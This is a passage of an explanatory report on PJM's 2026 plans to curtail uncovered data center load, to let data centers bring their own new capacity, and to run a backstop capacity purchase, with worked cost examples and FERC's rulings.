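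PJM deliberately placed cuts to new data centers before demand response. It argued that using demand response first would shield these data centers from most shortages and give them less reason to bring new capacity. This argument about incentives is sound, but the region's 7,017 MW of demand response will cost about $832 million a year at the July 2026 auction price. PJM would be holding back a service that customers had already paid for while cutting power to data centers that had not volunteered.

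### What would trigger the cuts

Two problems could lead PJM to order the cuts. The more familiar is a shortage of generation. PJM keeps some plants and flexible customers in reserve to replace the output of a large plant that fails without warning. It could order cuts once its operators determined that the supply available at market prices "may not be sufficient" to keep the required reserves.

So the cuts could begin while there was still enough power for everyone. Waiting longer would be risky because a grid with no reserves is one breakdown away from blackouts, and data centers need some time to respond. But starting early would leave a lot to the operators' judgment. PJM planned to work out the details with its members after the filing and put them in Manual 13, its handbook for emergencies.

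The other trigger is an overload on one of a few critical power lines. If the flow on such a line exceeds its limit, the voltage can collapse over a wide area and cause outages to spread. In Pilong's example, a group of lines in West Virginia that carries power toward Dominion's area in Virginia is close to its limit. Cutting demand in Ohio might do nothing to relieve it. PJM would use a computer model of the grid to find where a reduction would help most and order cuts only there.

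This second trigger makes the rule less predictable for data centers in Virginia. PJM might have plenty of generation farther west and still order cuts near Washington because the lines could not carry enough power there. But under the yearly test, PJM could use this step for an overloaded line only if the region as a whole lacked enough capacity for the year. Otherwise, it would have to use its existing measures.

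### Who picks the data centers

When PJM ordered a cut, it would tell each utility how many megawatts to cut, but not which customers to cut. National reliability standards require distributors to follow such an order unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. How a utility made the cut would depend on its contracts and state-approved plans. A utility ordered to cut 600 MW from 1,200 MW of uncovered load could ask every site to cut its use by half, switch off half of the sites, or rotate the cuts among them.

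This division of labor already exists for rolling blackouts, and FERC described it in a 2004 order about utilities joining PJM. A central issue before FERC was whether the same arrangement was lawful for a rule aimed at one group of retail customers.

The filing was inconsistent about how much freedom states would have. In its covering letter, PJM wrote that states could use their own definition of a large load and decide which customers to cut. But the proposed tariff required distributors to make the cuts "among the Eligible New Large Loads" in their areas, meaning the sites that met PJM's own definitions. A state that spread the cuts over all large customers, old and new, would arguably have broken the tariff, even though the covering letter allowed it.

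PJM also pointed to work already under way in Virginia, where the state's utility regulator and the Data Center Coalition had promised to write model rules for such cuts by 1 February 2027, which other states could adopt. Under their outline, however, utilities would cut large customers or require them to use backup generators only after PJM had exhausted its other resources, including demand response. That is near the end of PJM's list, several steps after PJM wanted the cuts to start. If Virginia had adopted such rules unchanged, its utilities could have received an order from PJM before state rules allowed them to pass it on to data centers.

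The market monitor had warned in June that utilities might not choose the data centers without capacity when deciding whose power to cut. The filing did not fully remove that risk. PJM could be confident that electricity use would fall as ordered, because distributors must obey its emergency orders. But its promise to spare households depended on each state having a workable plan by June 2027.

### Payment for the cuts

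A data center that reduced its demand on PJM's order could receive up to 50% of PJM's non-performance charge, the penalty that a power plant pays for each megawatt-hour it fails to deliver in a serious emergency. PJM chose half because the cuts would come at an earlier stage, when a reduction is valuable but not yet critical. It took the figure from another of its rules, which FERC (2026) accepted in June. Starting with the 2028/2029 delivery year, that rule charges demand response the same rate for failing to deliver outside the most serious emergencies.

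Here is an example with an invented penalty of $3,000 per megawatt-hour. The maximum payment would be $1,500. If a 500 MW data center went entirely off the grid for eight hours, as long as PJM's demand response call on 2 July 2026, the sum would be:

*500 MW × 8 hours × $1,500 = $6 million*

At $325 per MW-day, 500 MW of capacity costs about $59 million a year. The data center would need about ten such days to earn that back, and it would get nothing in a year without cuts. The payment would partly compensate for an interruption, but it would not make less reliable service a bargain, as the first version of the plan might have done.

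The company could also waive the payment, as the board had suggested in July, or accept less. At $500 per megawatt-hour, it would receive $2 million for the same eight hours.

The distributor would normally make the payment and collect the money from customers in its area, under state rules. It could also ask PJM to handle the billing and tell PJM which companies to pay and which to charge. If a million customers in one area shared the $6 million equally, each would pay $6. A state could instead put the whole cost on other large users. If the state did nothing and the data center did not start its own case, PJM would treat the payment as waived, so the "credit" in PJM's public summary was not guaranteed.

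### How often it might happen

PJM did not predict how often it would order cuts. Its public summary described the service as a tool for "severe heat or cold or other extreme conditions", and in July PJM had called the conditions specific and limited. Neither the covering letter nor Pilong's affidavit estimates the number of days or hours of cuts, or limits them. This was a serious omission for companies deciding how many generators to install or how much to pay for new capacity.

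PJM would presumably cut power to new data centers much more often than once a decade, even though its reliability standard is one day in ten years. That standard refers to days when even demand response, which counts as capacity, has run out. The new cuts would come before demand response.

Recent calls for demand response are a better guide, because PJM would normally order the new cuts before calling on demand response. PJM made such calls on at least three days in less than two months during the heat waves of May and July 2026. Even if the rule had been in force in July, it would not have applied, because PJM's main auction for that year had narrowly met the requirement. In the years the rule was meant for, PJM would have less capacity to spare, and similar weather would probably bring more calls. On some days, the data centers' reduction might be enough that PJM would not need demand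 response.

These comparisons are a rough guide at best, but they suggest cuts on a few days a year that could last most of an afternoon and evening. There might be none in a mild summer, and there could be many more in a hot one with several large plants out of service. A data center's exposure would also depend on how its utility shared out the cuts.

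## August 2026: how a data center could avoid the cuts

A new data center could avoid the early cuts by arranging enough new capacity to cover its demand. The industry often calls this "bring your own generation". PJM called it Bring Your Own New Capacity (BYONC), which is more accurate because batteries and demand response could count as well as power plants. The data center's owner would not have to own the equipment or put it next door. For example, a company could contract with a new gas plant in Ohio to cover a new data center in Virginia.

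PJM defined BYONC as a number of accredited megawatts, not as a particular plant. A data center could therefore combine capacity from several plants, and one plant could cover several data centers. For example, the owner of a new gas plant with 750 MW of accredited capacity could sell 400 MW to one data center and 350 MW to another. PJM expected this to make deals easier, since few power plants are exactly the right size for one customer.

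A Virginia data center that had paid for a plant in Ohio would be exempt from the early cuts, even though the plant may be of little help to Virginia in some emergencies. Dominion's area in Virginia and ComEd's area around Chicago can't import as much capacity as they would need in those emergencies, according to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026).

### What counts as new

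The capacity had to come from one of these sources:

- a new power plant or battery, including one that takes over the grid connection of a plant that has closed or had announced its closure by 10 April 2026
- an upgrade that increases both an existing plant's size and its rights to use the grid
- new equipment that uses spare room on an existing plant's grid connection
- a plant that closed before 10 April 2026 and returns to service
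- the extra capacity gained by converting a plant to a more efficient fuel
- demand response from sites that had not already reduced the region's need for capacity

The April date would stop an owner from closing a working plant, reopening it and selling it as new. The list leaves out old plants that are kept open, so a company that paid a coal plant to postpone its closure would get no credit, even though the region would have more power as a result. PJM would have found such deals hard to police, because any owner could threaten to close a plant in order to sell its capacity to a data center.

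Capacity that first sold in the December 2025 or July 2026 auction could still count as new, because sellers in those auctions had not known about the new limits. The two auctions secured about 1,300 MW from new plants and upgrades, whose owners had committed to supply it before PJM filed these rules. A data center that bought the rights to some of that capacity would become exempt from the cuts without adding to the region's supply. From the 2029/2030 auction on, capacity would not qualify if it had sold in an earlier auction that left out the data center's demand.

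### Registering an arrangement

A data center would get credit for new capacity in two steps:

1. The load-serving entity or the electric distributor tells PJM which data center and which capacity belong together. PJM could also accept this information from the data center itself or from others.
2. The owner of the capacity, or whoever has the right to sell it, certifies that the arrangement exists and promises to follow PJM's auction rules.

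PJM would then check that the capacity met the definition, that the equipment could provide the stated amount, and that nobody had assigned the same megawatts to another data center. If the capacity passed these checks, PJM would record the arrangement in the Large Load Registry.

The arrangement would last until the data center closed for good. A company could not sell its capacity to another data center, even capacity it no longer needed. PJM argued that such trading would make the program much more complicated and might leave some data centers rushing to find replacement capacity. But companies could arrange more capacity than they needed at first. For example, a site that opened with 200 MW of demand could already have arranged 500 MW of capacity. If its demand never grew, the extra capacity would still help the region, but no other data center could claim it.

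An arrangement would take effect only when the capacity had sold in one of PJM's auctions for the delivery year in question. PJM also set deadlines for reporting it:

| Delivery year | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 2027/2028 and 2028/2029 | 1 April before the year begins |
| 2029/2030 | 50 days before the main auction, or 30 days before PJM publishes its figures for the follow-up auctions |
| 2030/2031 and later | 30 days before PJM publishes its figures for the auction |

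The main auction for 2029/2030 was due to start on 9 December 2026, so its first deadline was 20 October, only eight days after the rules would have taken effect. But FERC rejected both the BYONC rules and the cuts on 9 October, as Troutman Energy Report noted.

### Ten years at a price of zero

The owner of the new capacity would have to offer it in PJM's auctions at a price of zero for ten consecutive years. The zero offer ensures that the capacity sells, so PJM can count on it. Such a seller, known as a price taker, still receives the auction's clearing price. At the 2029/2030 price cap of $337.83 per MW-day, 100 MW of accredited capacity would earn $12.3 million a year.

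During those ten years the owner could not sell the capacity to another region. If the plant was not ready in time, the seller would pay PJM's usual penalties. PJM's covering letter doesn't make clear whether the data center would then lose its protection from the cuts, which matters because many power projects are late.

The data center would keep its credit permanently, but the owner's special duties would expire after ten years, or sooner if the region had enough capacity for three years in a row. This may not matter for gas plants, since most run for decades. A battery, however, could wear out long before the data center closes, and PJM would then have to find capacity for a customer it still counted as covered.

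### Covering 500 MW

The filing described the required amount of capacity in several ways. The board's July decision, as PJM quoted it, called for new supply "in sufficient quantity to cover" each new large load, without specifying how to measure that quantity. The proposed duty on load-serving entities referred to new resources equal to the customer's "peak load (in MW)". Elsewhere, PJM defined BYONC in accredited megawatts but compared its "installed capacity equivalent" with the load. A reader could reasonably conclude that a 500 MW data center needed a 500 MW power plant.

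The formula in the proposed tariff gives a different answer:

*Uncovered load = peak load − (new accredited capacity ÷ forecast pool requirement)*

A share of PJM's backstop purchase would count in the same way. The forecast pool requirement is the accredited capacity PJM needs for each megawatt of forecast peak demand. Rocha-Garrido (2026), in *Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR)*, calculated it for 2029/2030. PJM wants its plants' total installed capacity to exceed peak demand by 20.4%, and it accredits 76.68% of that capacity on average, so the requirement is 1.204 × 0.7668 = 0.9232.

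A 500 MW data center would therefore need 500 × 0.9232 = 461.6 MW of accredited capacity. This is less than 500 MW because accreditation already allows for breakdowns and bad weather. Supplying it would take plants with a combined full size of about 602 MW at the average rating. PJM's phrase "installed capacity equivalent" was misleading because dividing accredited capacity by 0.9232 gives the load it can cover, not the size of a plant.

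The size of the plant a company needs depends heavily on its type. The table uses the ratings in PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*.

| New capacity | Share accredited | Full size needed for 500 MW of load |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 481 MW |
| Gas, combined cycle (the efficient type) | 75% | 615 MW |
| Gas turbine with a second fuel | 76% | 607 MW |
| Gas turbine without one | 59% | 782 MW |
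| 10-hour battery | 76% | 607 MW |
| 4-hour battery | 57% | 810 MW |
| Onshore wind | 37% | 1,248 MW |
| Solar panels that follow the sun | 7% | 6,594 MW |

Covering one data center's demand with solar alone would take more than a quarter of the sun-tracking solar that Rocha-Garrido assumed for the whole region. Solar still produces useful energy, but most of PJM's shortage risk is now in winter, often when the sun is low or has set.

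If a company arranged too little capacity, only the remainder of its load would stay exposed:

| Capacity arranged for a 500 MW data center | Accredited capacity | Load covered | Load exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW combined-cycle gas plant | 375 MW | 406 MW | 94 MW |
| 400 MW combined-cycle gas plant and 200 MW of 4-hour batteries | 414 MW | 448 MW | 52 MW |
| 500 MW of 4-hour batteries | 285 MW | 309 MW | 191 MW |
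| 500 MW of sun-tracking solar | 35 MW | 38 MW | 462 MW |

Even a gas plant as large as the data center would leave almost a fifth of the load uncovered.

PJM would lock in the accredited value in the first year of the arrangement. Between the 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 auctions, the rating of a gas turbine without a second fuel fell from 67% to 59%. 1,000 MW of such turbines would cover 713 MW of load in 2028/2029 but only 639 MW in 2029/2030. A data center that registered them for 2028/2029 would keep credit for 713 MW.

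Rocha-Garrido attributed most of the lower ratings to winter's larger share of the risk. Data centers are part of the cause, because they are growing so fast that they use more power in January than in the previous summer. Electric heating also adds to winter demand, while rooftop solar reduces the peak only in summer. A fixed value makes a contract easier to finance, but it also means that the rest of the region will have to make up the difference if ratings keep falling.

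### Using demand response as a bridge

A data center might be able to cover most of its load without a new power plant. PJM wrote that new large users could rely on "existing (or their own)" ability to reduce demand as a "bridge to power" until new plants opened. A company with enough backup generators could apparently enroll its own data center in demand response and count that as BYONC.

At the 2029/2030 rating of 90%, a 500 MW data center that could switch entirely to backup power would have 450 MW of accredited capacity. That would cover 487 MW of its load and leave 13 MW exposed to the cuts. At the price cap, it would earn about $55 million a year, almost as much as the $57 million it would owe for capacity.

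The data center would still have to cut its demand when PJM called on demand response, but the cut would come one step later in the emergency sequence. It might come later still if the permits for the data center's generators allowed them to run only in a level-two emergency. Each year for ten years, the company would have to show PJM that it could make the cut, unless it arranged a replacement, such as a new power plant, for the remaining years.

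This route has some value to other customers, because PJM would gain a large reduction that the seller had firmly promised. But the generators would have been on the site anyway, and other customers would now help pay for their use. The data center would also have much less reason to bring a power plant, although PJM had put the early cuts before demand response to preserve that incentive.

### Taking uncovered load out of the auction

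The filing also explained how PJM would carry out its board's decision to stop buying capacity for additional large users, starting with the 2029/2030 auction. PJM would leave these users out of the demand curve until they had new capacity to supply them, even if the region was not short enough of capacity that year for PJM to cut their power.

PJM would keep the amount of new large load that was already in its 2028/2029 forecast, because it had included that load in the July 2026 auction. For later growth, the calculation was:

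*Excluded capacity = (new large load in the forecast − the amount in the 2028/2029 forecast − later growth with new capacity) × forecast pool requirement*

Suppose the forecast for 2029/2030 includes 5,000 MW of new large load, 2,000 MW of which was already in the previous year's forecast. New capacity covers 1,000 MW of the 3,000 MW of growth. PJM would leave out the remaining 2,000 MW of growth and try to buy about 1,846 MW less accredited capacity.

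If a data center arranged enough capacity, PJM would add its demand and the new supply to the same auction. A 500 MW data center would add 461.6 MW to both demand and supply. Because the new supply would enter at a price of zero, the price for everyone else should stay about the same. PJM would make a similar calculation for areas with their own demand curves, such as Dominion's, but would count only capacity inside the area. The demand of a Virginia data center with a plant in Ohio would therefore return to the regional curve but not to Dominion's.

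A hypothetical example shows how the exclusion could save other customers money. Those customers need 10,000 MW of accredited capacity, and new data centers without their own supply need another 1,000 MW. Sellers offer 9,500 MW at $150 per MW-day or less, another 700 MW at $200 and another 500 MW at $300. The price cap is $325. For simplicity, PJM tries to buy a fixed amount instead of using a sloping demand curve.

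| | All load included | Uncovered load excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity PJM tries to buy | 11,000 MW | 10,000 MW |
| Capacity it buys | 10,700 MW | 10,000 MW |
| Price per MW-day | $325 | $200 |
| Total cost for the year | $1.27 billion | $730 million |
| Shortfall against the needs of all customers | 300 MW | 1,000 MW |

If the data centers pay for capacity in proportion to their demand, the other customers' bill falls from about $1.15 billion to $664 million. But PJM also does not buy 700 MW of available capacity. The owners of those plants could keep them open and sell energy, close them, or sell to another region, and they would have no obligation to PJM in a shortage. The savings therefore come partly from buying less protection against shortages, and the data centers would be the first to lose power as a result.

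The exclusion could also let PJM make the early cuts in more years. PJM would subtract the uncovered load when it drew the demand curve, but it would apparently still count that load in the reliability requirement it uses to test for a shortfall. In the example, PJM buys all the capacity it planned to buy but still ends up 1,000 MW below that requirement, so a data center without new capacity could face cuts.

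In the first year, the savings would probably have been small or zero. PJM's chief executive, Mills (2026), estimated in a 1 September letter to Maryland's consumer advocate that bringing the 2029/2030 price below the cap would take a "substantial load reduction". PJM's figures support this. PJM expected peak demand to grow by 5,963 MW from the year before. Even if all of that growth came from uncovered data centers, PJM would leave out only about 5,500 MW of accredited capacity. The July auction had fallen 6,831 MW short, and Rocha-Garrido's estimates imply that supply would tighten by roughly another 1,300 MW. The remaining gap would be about 2,600 MW, and the price would still be at the cap.

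The exclusion might have been worth more in later years, since FERC had approved the cap only through 2029/2030. The consumer advocate also worried that the forecast included data centers that would not open in time. Mills replied that such projects would probably not report any new capacity, so under the exclusion PJM would remove them from the demand curve, and customers would no longer have to pay for capacity to serve them.

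### Whether new plants could arrive in time

Developers have proposed far more capacity than PJM needs. On 3 August 2026 PJM announced that 715 projects, totaling 201.5 GW at full output, had qualified for the first study cycle of its new connection process. Gas made up 99.8 GW, batteries and other storage 60 GW, and nuclear 17.3 GW, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. At the 2029/2030 ratings, those three alone would provide more than 100 GW of accredited capacity, many times the shortfall in the July auction.

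Most of these projects will probably never open. FERC cited PJM's figures for what happened to the 324 GW of projects that had applied for a connection since 2020:

| Status by April 2026 | Full size |
|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 217 GW |
| Still waiting for studies | 30 GW |
| Signed a connection agreement but not completed | 54 GW |
| In service | 23 GW |

Only about one megawatt in fourteen had reached service. If the first cycle did no better, it would add perhaps 8 or 9 GW of accredited capacity, enough to close the current gap but not to keep up with several years of growth. That comparison is somewhat pessimistic, because many of the signed projects may still open. The new process also screens out weaker applications by requiring deposits and proof that the developer controls the site. PJM rejected 96 of the 811 proposals before studying them.

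The new studies should take one to two years. A project that finished them in early 2028 and took three years to build would open in 2031, almost four years after the date by which PJM wanted to be able to make the cuts.

The projects with signed agreements are a more promising source for the late 2020s because they have finished their studies. But many were delayed or not being built, and in August PJM again blamed permits and equipment shortages. *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026), by the head of a trade group for power producers, instead attributed the delays to developers' need for contracts with data centers and more transmission lines.

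Both explanations are plausible, but BYONC could help with only one of them. A developer who relies on the capacity auction learns the price one year at a time. A data center could offer a contract for ten years or longer, which would make it much easier to borrow money for construction. But a contract wouldn't get the developer a permit or an earlier delivery date for a gas turbine.

PJM had already tried to speed up the best projects in 2025, when it chose 51 of them, totaling 11.8 GW at full capacity, for a one-time priority review. PJM estimated that the review could bring about 10 GW into service 18 months sooner, Utility Dive reported. PJM expected to finish negotiating connection agreements for these projects in February 2027.

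The express route that FERC approved in June 2026, for up to ten large projects a year, had stricter conditions. An independent engineer had to verify a construction schedule that showed the plant operating within 36 months of the application. In return, PJM expected to complete a connection agreement in about ten months. The route was to close at the end of 2027.

The first applications were possible at the end of July 2026, so a plant that used all 36 months would open around the end of July 2029. PJM's early cuts could have begun more than two years earlier. Ten plants of the minimum size, 250 MW accredited, could cover about 2.7 GW of data centers, though larger plants could cover more. That 2.7 GW is less than half of the growth in peak demand that PJM expected between 2028/2029 and 2029/2030.

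Several companies doubted that even this schedule was realistic. PSEG, which owns a large New Jersey utility, told FERC that the ten months needed for an agreement would leave only about two years for permits and construction. It considered this timeline unreasonable for many gas plants because of the long wait for equipment. Oklo, a reactor developer, said licensing alone would rule out nuclear plants. FERC replied that slower projects could use the ordinary process, and that no entry requirement could remove every cause of delay.

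Batteries might be ready sooner than gas plants, particularly where they could share an existing grid connection. FERC had made such sharing easier in 2025, and PJM's rules would count the added capacity as new. A company could also upgrade an existing plant or use demand response while it waited. A new gas plant would almost certainly be too late for a data center opening in September 2027. If the company ordered one in October 2026 and it took the four to six years that PJM's chief economist considered typical, the plant would open between late 2030 and late 2032. Without another way to avoid the cuts, the data center would be exposed to them for at least its first three years.

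## July to November 2026: the backstop purchase of new capacity

A data center could also have avoided the early cuts by receiving a share of new capacity that PJM bought, instead of arranging its own. PJM filed its plan for this purchase, the Reliability Backstop Procurement, on 31 July 2026 and its plan for the cuts on 13 August. At the ratio of capacity to demand that PJM uses for 2029/2030, the 6,831 MW it wanted to buy could have covered about 7,400 MW of new demand. By November, PJM had postponed the purchase to the spring of 2027, and analysts thought it might shrink by 90%.

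### What PJM wanted to buy

The target equaled the shortfall in the July capacity auction. National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026), a law-firm summary, puts the shortfall at about 60 GW. This is almost certainly a mistake, since 60 GW would be more than 40% of all the capacity PJM secured in that auction. The mistake may come from the 70 GW of growth that PJM expects by 2038, which the summary also mentions.

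To avoid buying capacity twice for the same demand, PJM would lower the target by the amount of:

- new capacity for which data centers or their suppliers had already signed contracts
- new plants in a utility's approved long-term resource plan
- demand that large sites had committed to reduce

For example, if data centers signed contracts for 2,000 MW and utilities had approval for another 1,000 MW, PJM would buy 3,831 MW. PJM would continue the matching service it had started in June alongside the purchase. A developer who found no customer there could make PJM an offer, but could not withdraw it later to sign a private contract.

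PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), the detailed terms its board approved in July, opened the purchase to new plants, batteries and demand response. Capacity that had sold in an earlier auction was ineligible, and the rest had to be in service by 1 June 2032. Firms offering demand response had to name the sites and show contracts with them for the full 15 years. Few factories or stores can plan that far ahead, so this condition probably ruled out most new demand response.

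New plants and batteries also had to raise the maximum output of their site. This requirement excluded batteries that share a solar farm's grid connection and supply power after sunset. NRDC's *PJM Plan Would Improve Grid Reliability, but Not Electricity Prices* (2026) called such projects one of the fastest ways to add capacity and called their exclusion inexplicable. The criticism is persuasive, because PJM's own rules on Bring Your Own New Capacity would have counted them.

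PJM would choose the projects that could start earliest, and use price only to rank those with the same starting year. It would choose a battery offered at $600 per MW-day for 2029 over a gas plant offered at $400 for 2030. But winning projects would get no priority in the grid connection queue, so many would still have to wait for PJM's studies.

### Contracts and cost

The contracts would run from June 2028 to May 2043. A plant that opened later would get a shorter contract with the same end date, so one that opened in June 2032 would have 11 years. Each seller would receive the price it offered. PJM would accept offers only as long as their average price, weighted by size, stayed at or below $555 per MW-day, the highest price on the July auction's demand curve before the cap.

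The $555 limit applied to the average price, so individual offers could exceed it. For example, PJM could buy 4,000 MW at $450 and 2,831 MW at $700, for an average of about $554. ElectronEconomics (2026), an energy newsletter, wrote that the capacity would clear at $555, but not every seller would get that price.

The cost at that limit would be:

*6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days = $1.38 billion a year*

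Over 15 years this comes to $20.8 billion, close to NRDC's published figure of "up to $20 billion". The total would be lower if some plants opened late, and about $15.2 billion if all of them opened in June 2032.

Only part of this money would come from a special charge. As with BYONC, the plants would enter PJM's ordinary auctions at a price of zero and receive the clearing price. A "contract for differences" would then make up the difference between the clearing price and the contract price. The table shows how the $1.38 billion would divide at different auction prices.

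| Ordinary auction price per MW-day | Paid through the auction | Paid through the special charge |
|---|---|---|
| $175 | $436 million | $947 million |
| $325 | $810 million | $573 million |
| $555 | $1.38 billion | Nothing |

If the auction price rose above the contract price, a contract of this kind would normally require the seller to pay back the difference.

The purchase looks inexpensive compared with removing the price cap, which would have added $13.3 billion to the yearly cost of the July auction, nearly all of it for existing plants. The backstop would pay a premium only to new plants, totaling at most $573 million a year with the ordinary price at $325. But developers may learn to wait for special contracts, which would make the ordinary auction even less effective at attracting new plants.

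Sellers would bear some of the risk. If PJM lowered a plant's accredited capacity, its owner would be paid for less capacity. If a plant was late, its owner would owe a fifth of the contract price for each year of delay, or about $4 million a year for 100 MW at $555 per MW-day. PJM would cancel the contract after three years of delay. Sellers would have to deposit three years of these penalties with their offers, but would owe nothing if unfinished grid work was the only cause of the delay. A penalty of this size should discourage careless offers, but it could not speed up turbine deliveries.

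### Who would pay

PJM would divide the special charge in two steps:

1. Each utility's area would receive a share of the target in proportion to the growth in demand it expected between the summers of 2026 and 2028. That share would stay the same for all 15 years.
2. The electric distributor would assign the area's share to the load-serving entities there, preferably to those that supplied the new data centers. If it did not, PJM would spread the cost over all customers' suppliers in the area.

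Suppose an area expects 30% of the region's growth and PJM buys 6,000 MW at $555 per megawatt-day. The area would be responsible for 1,800 MW, and at an ordinary auction price of $325 its special charge would be about $151 million a year. If the distributor assigned nothing, and households and small businesses used 60% of the area's power, their suppliers would pay about $91 million of it.

PJM could not prevent this outcome by itself, because states decide how retail customers share costs. The board wrote in its July decision that "state action will be essential", the American Public Power Association (2026) reported. In January, the governors had promised to use all their available powers to charge data centers that had neither secured capacity nor agreed to power cuts, according to PJM's *Committees & Groups* page. But PJM acknowledged in the July terms that it was unclear who would pay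 in states without such rules.

Another problem was that the shares were fixed. If an area's utility expected 2,000 MW of data centers and only half of them opened, its customers would still pay for the full share until 2043.

PJM also wanted protection against electricity suppliers, or load-serving entities, that failed to pay. Each would have to post $1.5 million in collateral for every megawatt assigned to it, or $2.7 billion in total for the area in the example. At an auction price of $325, the special charge for one megawatt would total about $1.26 million over 15 years. A supplier would thus have to post more than it expected to owe, which would be very hard for a small company. If a supplier still defaulted, the others would cover the unpaid amount.

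A whole utility and its customers might also leave PJM during the 15 years. PJM proposed that a departing utility first pay its entire remaining share. For 1,000 MW with ten years left, that share could be about $2 billion at the full contract price.

### FERC's decision of 29 September

FERC ruled on the last of the 60 days. According to Troutman Energy Report, it accepted the plan but suspended it for five months, the longest suspension the Federal Power Act allows. It also opened a "paper hearing", conducted in writing, on how PJM would divide the cost, what a departing utility would owe and how much collateral suppliers must post. The hearing did not cover the target, the 15-year contracts or the limit on the average price.

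FERC also opened a section 206 case so that it could order changes after the hearing. But it encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a new version under section 205 that addressed FERC's concerns.

PJM later described the plan as "largely accepted", while Howland called the approval partial and reported that FERC had focused on the division of costs. Both descriptions are fair, because FERC accepted most of the design of the purchase but refused to let PJM go ahead before settling who would pay for it. PJM postponed the offer period, which it had planned to run from the next day until 21 October. FERC's chair criticized PJM, using the word "mess". The delay also meant PJM would miss the September date the White House and the governors had requested in January.

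The administration nevertheless sided with FERC. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), published on the day FERC rejected the early cuts, urged PJM to comply promptly. The department wanted large users to pay for the new plants and associated infrastructure, and it wanted PJM to use "accurate and transparent demand information". The second request turned out to matter at least as much as the first, because better demand information could remove most of the need for the purchase.

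### The revised plan

PJM filed a new version on 29 October. The table compares it with the July plan and draws on PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) and the July terms.

| | July plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Period for offers | 30 September to 21 October 2026 | 1 to 28 March 2027 |
| Results | By 2 December 2026 | 10 May 2027 |
| Target before deductions | 6,831 MW | Recalculated with newer information |
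| Basis for each area's share | Forecast growth from 2026 to 2028 | Firm growth in large loads, from the actual 2026 peak to the 2028/2029 forecast |
| Collateral from suppliers | $1.5 million per MW | A lower uniform rate |
| Leaving PJM | A departing utility pays its remaining share in advance | A departing supplier stays responsible for its charges until the contracts end |
| Opt-out for some municipal and cooperative utilities | Yes, with conditions | No |

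The $555 limit and the 15-year maximum stayed the same. PJM gave sellers more time to correct mistakes in their offers and stopped requiring developers to prove they controlled a project's site if PJM was already studying the project.

The most useful change is the word "firm," because a utility would have to report growth backed by commitments. An area would then be less likely to pay for data centers that existed only in a forecast. ICF, a consulting firm, concluded that the new version reduced the risks to utilities (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). But households in a state without rules for data centers could still pay part of the charge.

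Under the new dates, PJM would announce the winners less than 13 months before the 2028/2029 delivery year begins, too late for almost any new gas plant to be ready. Batteries might be ready in time, but much of the capacity would probably arrive in the years after the shortage it was meant to cover.

PJM had also wanted to finish the purchase before its next capacity auction, due to start on 9 December 2026. Now that the auction is due to come first, a developer with a new plant may have a reason to stay out of it. The July terms excluded capacity that had already sold in a main auction. If PJM applies that rule to the December auction, a developer that sells there for one year, at no more than about $338 per MW-day, could lose the chance of a much longer contract at a higher price.

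### From 6,831 MW to 630 MW

A few days after PJM filed the new version, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW. Howland reported that this was mainly because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large new users. At the $555 limit, 630 MW would cost about $128 million a year instead of $1.38 billion.

A small drop in demand can cause such a large drop in the shortage because the shortage is a small difference between two large numbers, the 156,013 MW that PJM calculated it needed for 2028/2029 and the 149,182 MW it had. The table shows how the shortage changes if the requirement changes and supply does not.

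| Change in the requirement | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% higher | 159,133 MW | 9,951 MW short |
| None | 156,013 MW | 6,831 MW short |
| 2% lower | 152,893 MW | 3,711 MW short |
| 4% lower | 149,772 MW | 590 MW short |
| 5% lower | 148,212 MW | 970 MW to spare |

A requirement about 4% lower would thus produce Jefferies' figure. That corresponds to about 6.7 GW less peak demand, or the demand of a few dozen large data centers.

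Some utilities had already begun to remove doubtful projects. On 31 July, the day PJM filed its first version, Exelon reported that the data center demand it considered highly probable had fallen by 40%, to 11 GW. Its chief financial officer, Jeanne Jones, said that transmission service agreements with customers had allowed it to weed out speculative projects (Howland, 2026, *Exelon 'high probability' data center load falls 40%*). The drop shows how much of a utility's list can disappear when customers have to commit, but it can't be subtracted from PJM's shortage because Exelon's figure isn't a forecast for the summer of 2028.

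PJM's annual review of the forecasts then became stricter. Twelve utilities presented their figures on 29 September, the day of FERC's decision. For projects due in the next few years, PJM now expects a firm commitment, such as a contract for electric service or construction, and it treats later projects as less certain. Utilities also had to let state regulators comment on their figures. PJM hired Charles River Associates, the consultancy that runs its matching service, to assess data center growth independently for the first time, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

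Another, less reassuring explanation is that the backstop gave utilities a strong reason to report less growth. Until 2026, when a utility overestimated its growth, the whole region shared most of the resulting capacity costs. Under the backstop, the utility's own area would pay for the extra growth for up to 15 years. In April, Ascend Analytics' *Key Implications of PJM’s Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process* predicted that forecasts would become more conservative, and the purchase much smaller, once the commitments carried real costs.

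Some of the megawatts that disappeared were probably for data centers that were never going to be built. Others may be for data centers that will open a year or two late, or that had not signed a contract by September. The forecasts alone cannot show how many megawatts fall into each group. If PJM buys 630 MW and the data centers open on time, the region will again be thousands of megawatts short, with little time to correct the mistake.

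The lower forecasts are also less informative about the years after 2028, and a shortage that shrinks in 2028 could worsen again by 2030. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study published in September for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM would have blackouts on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times its standard of one day in ten years. This is a scenario in which growth continues, not a prediction, and it depends on similarly uncertain assumptions about data centers.

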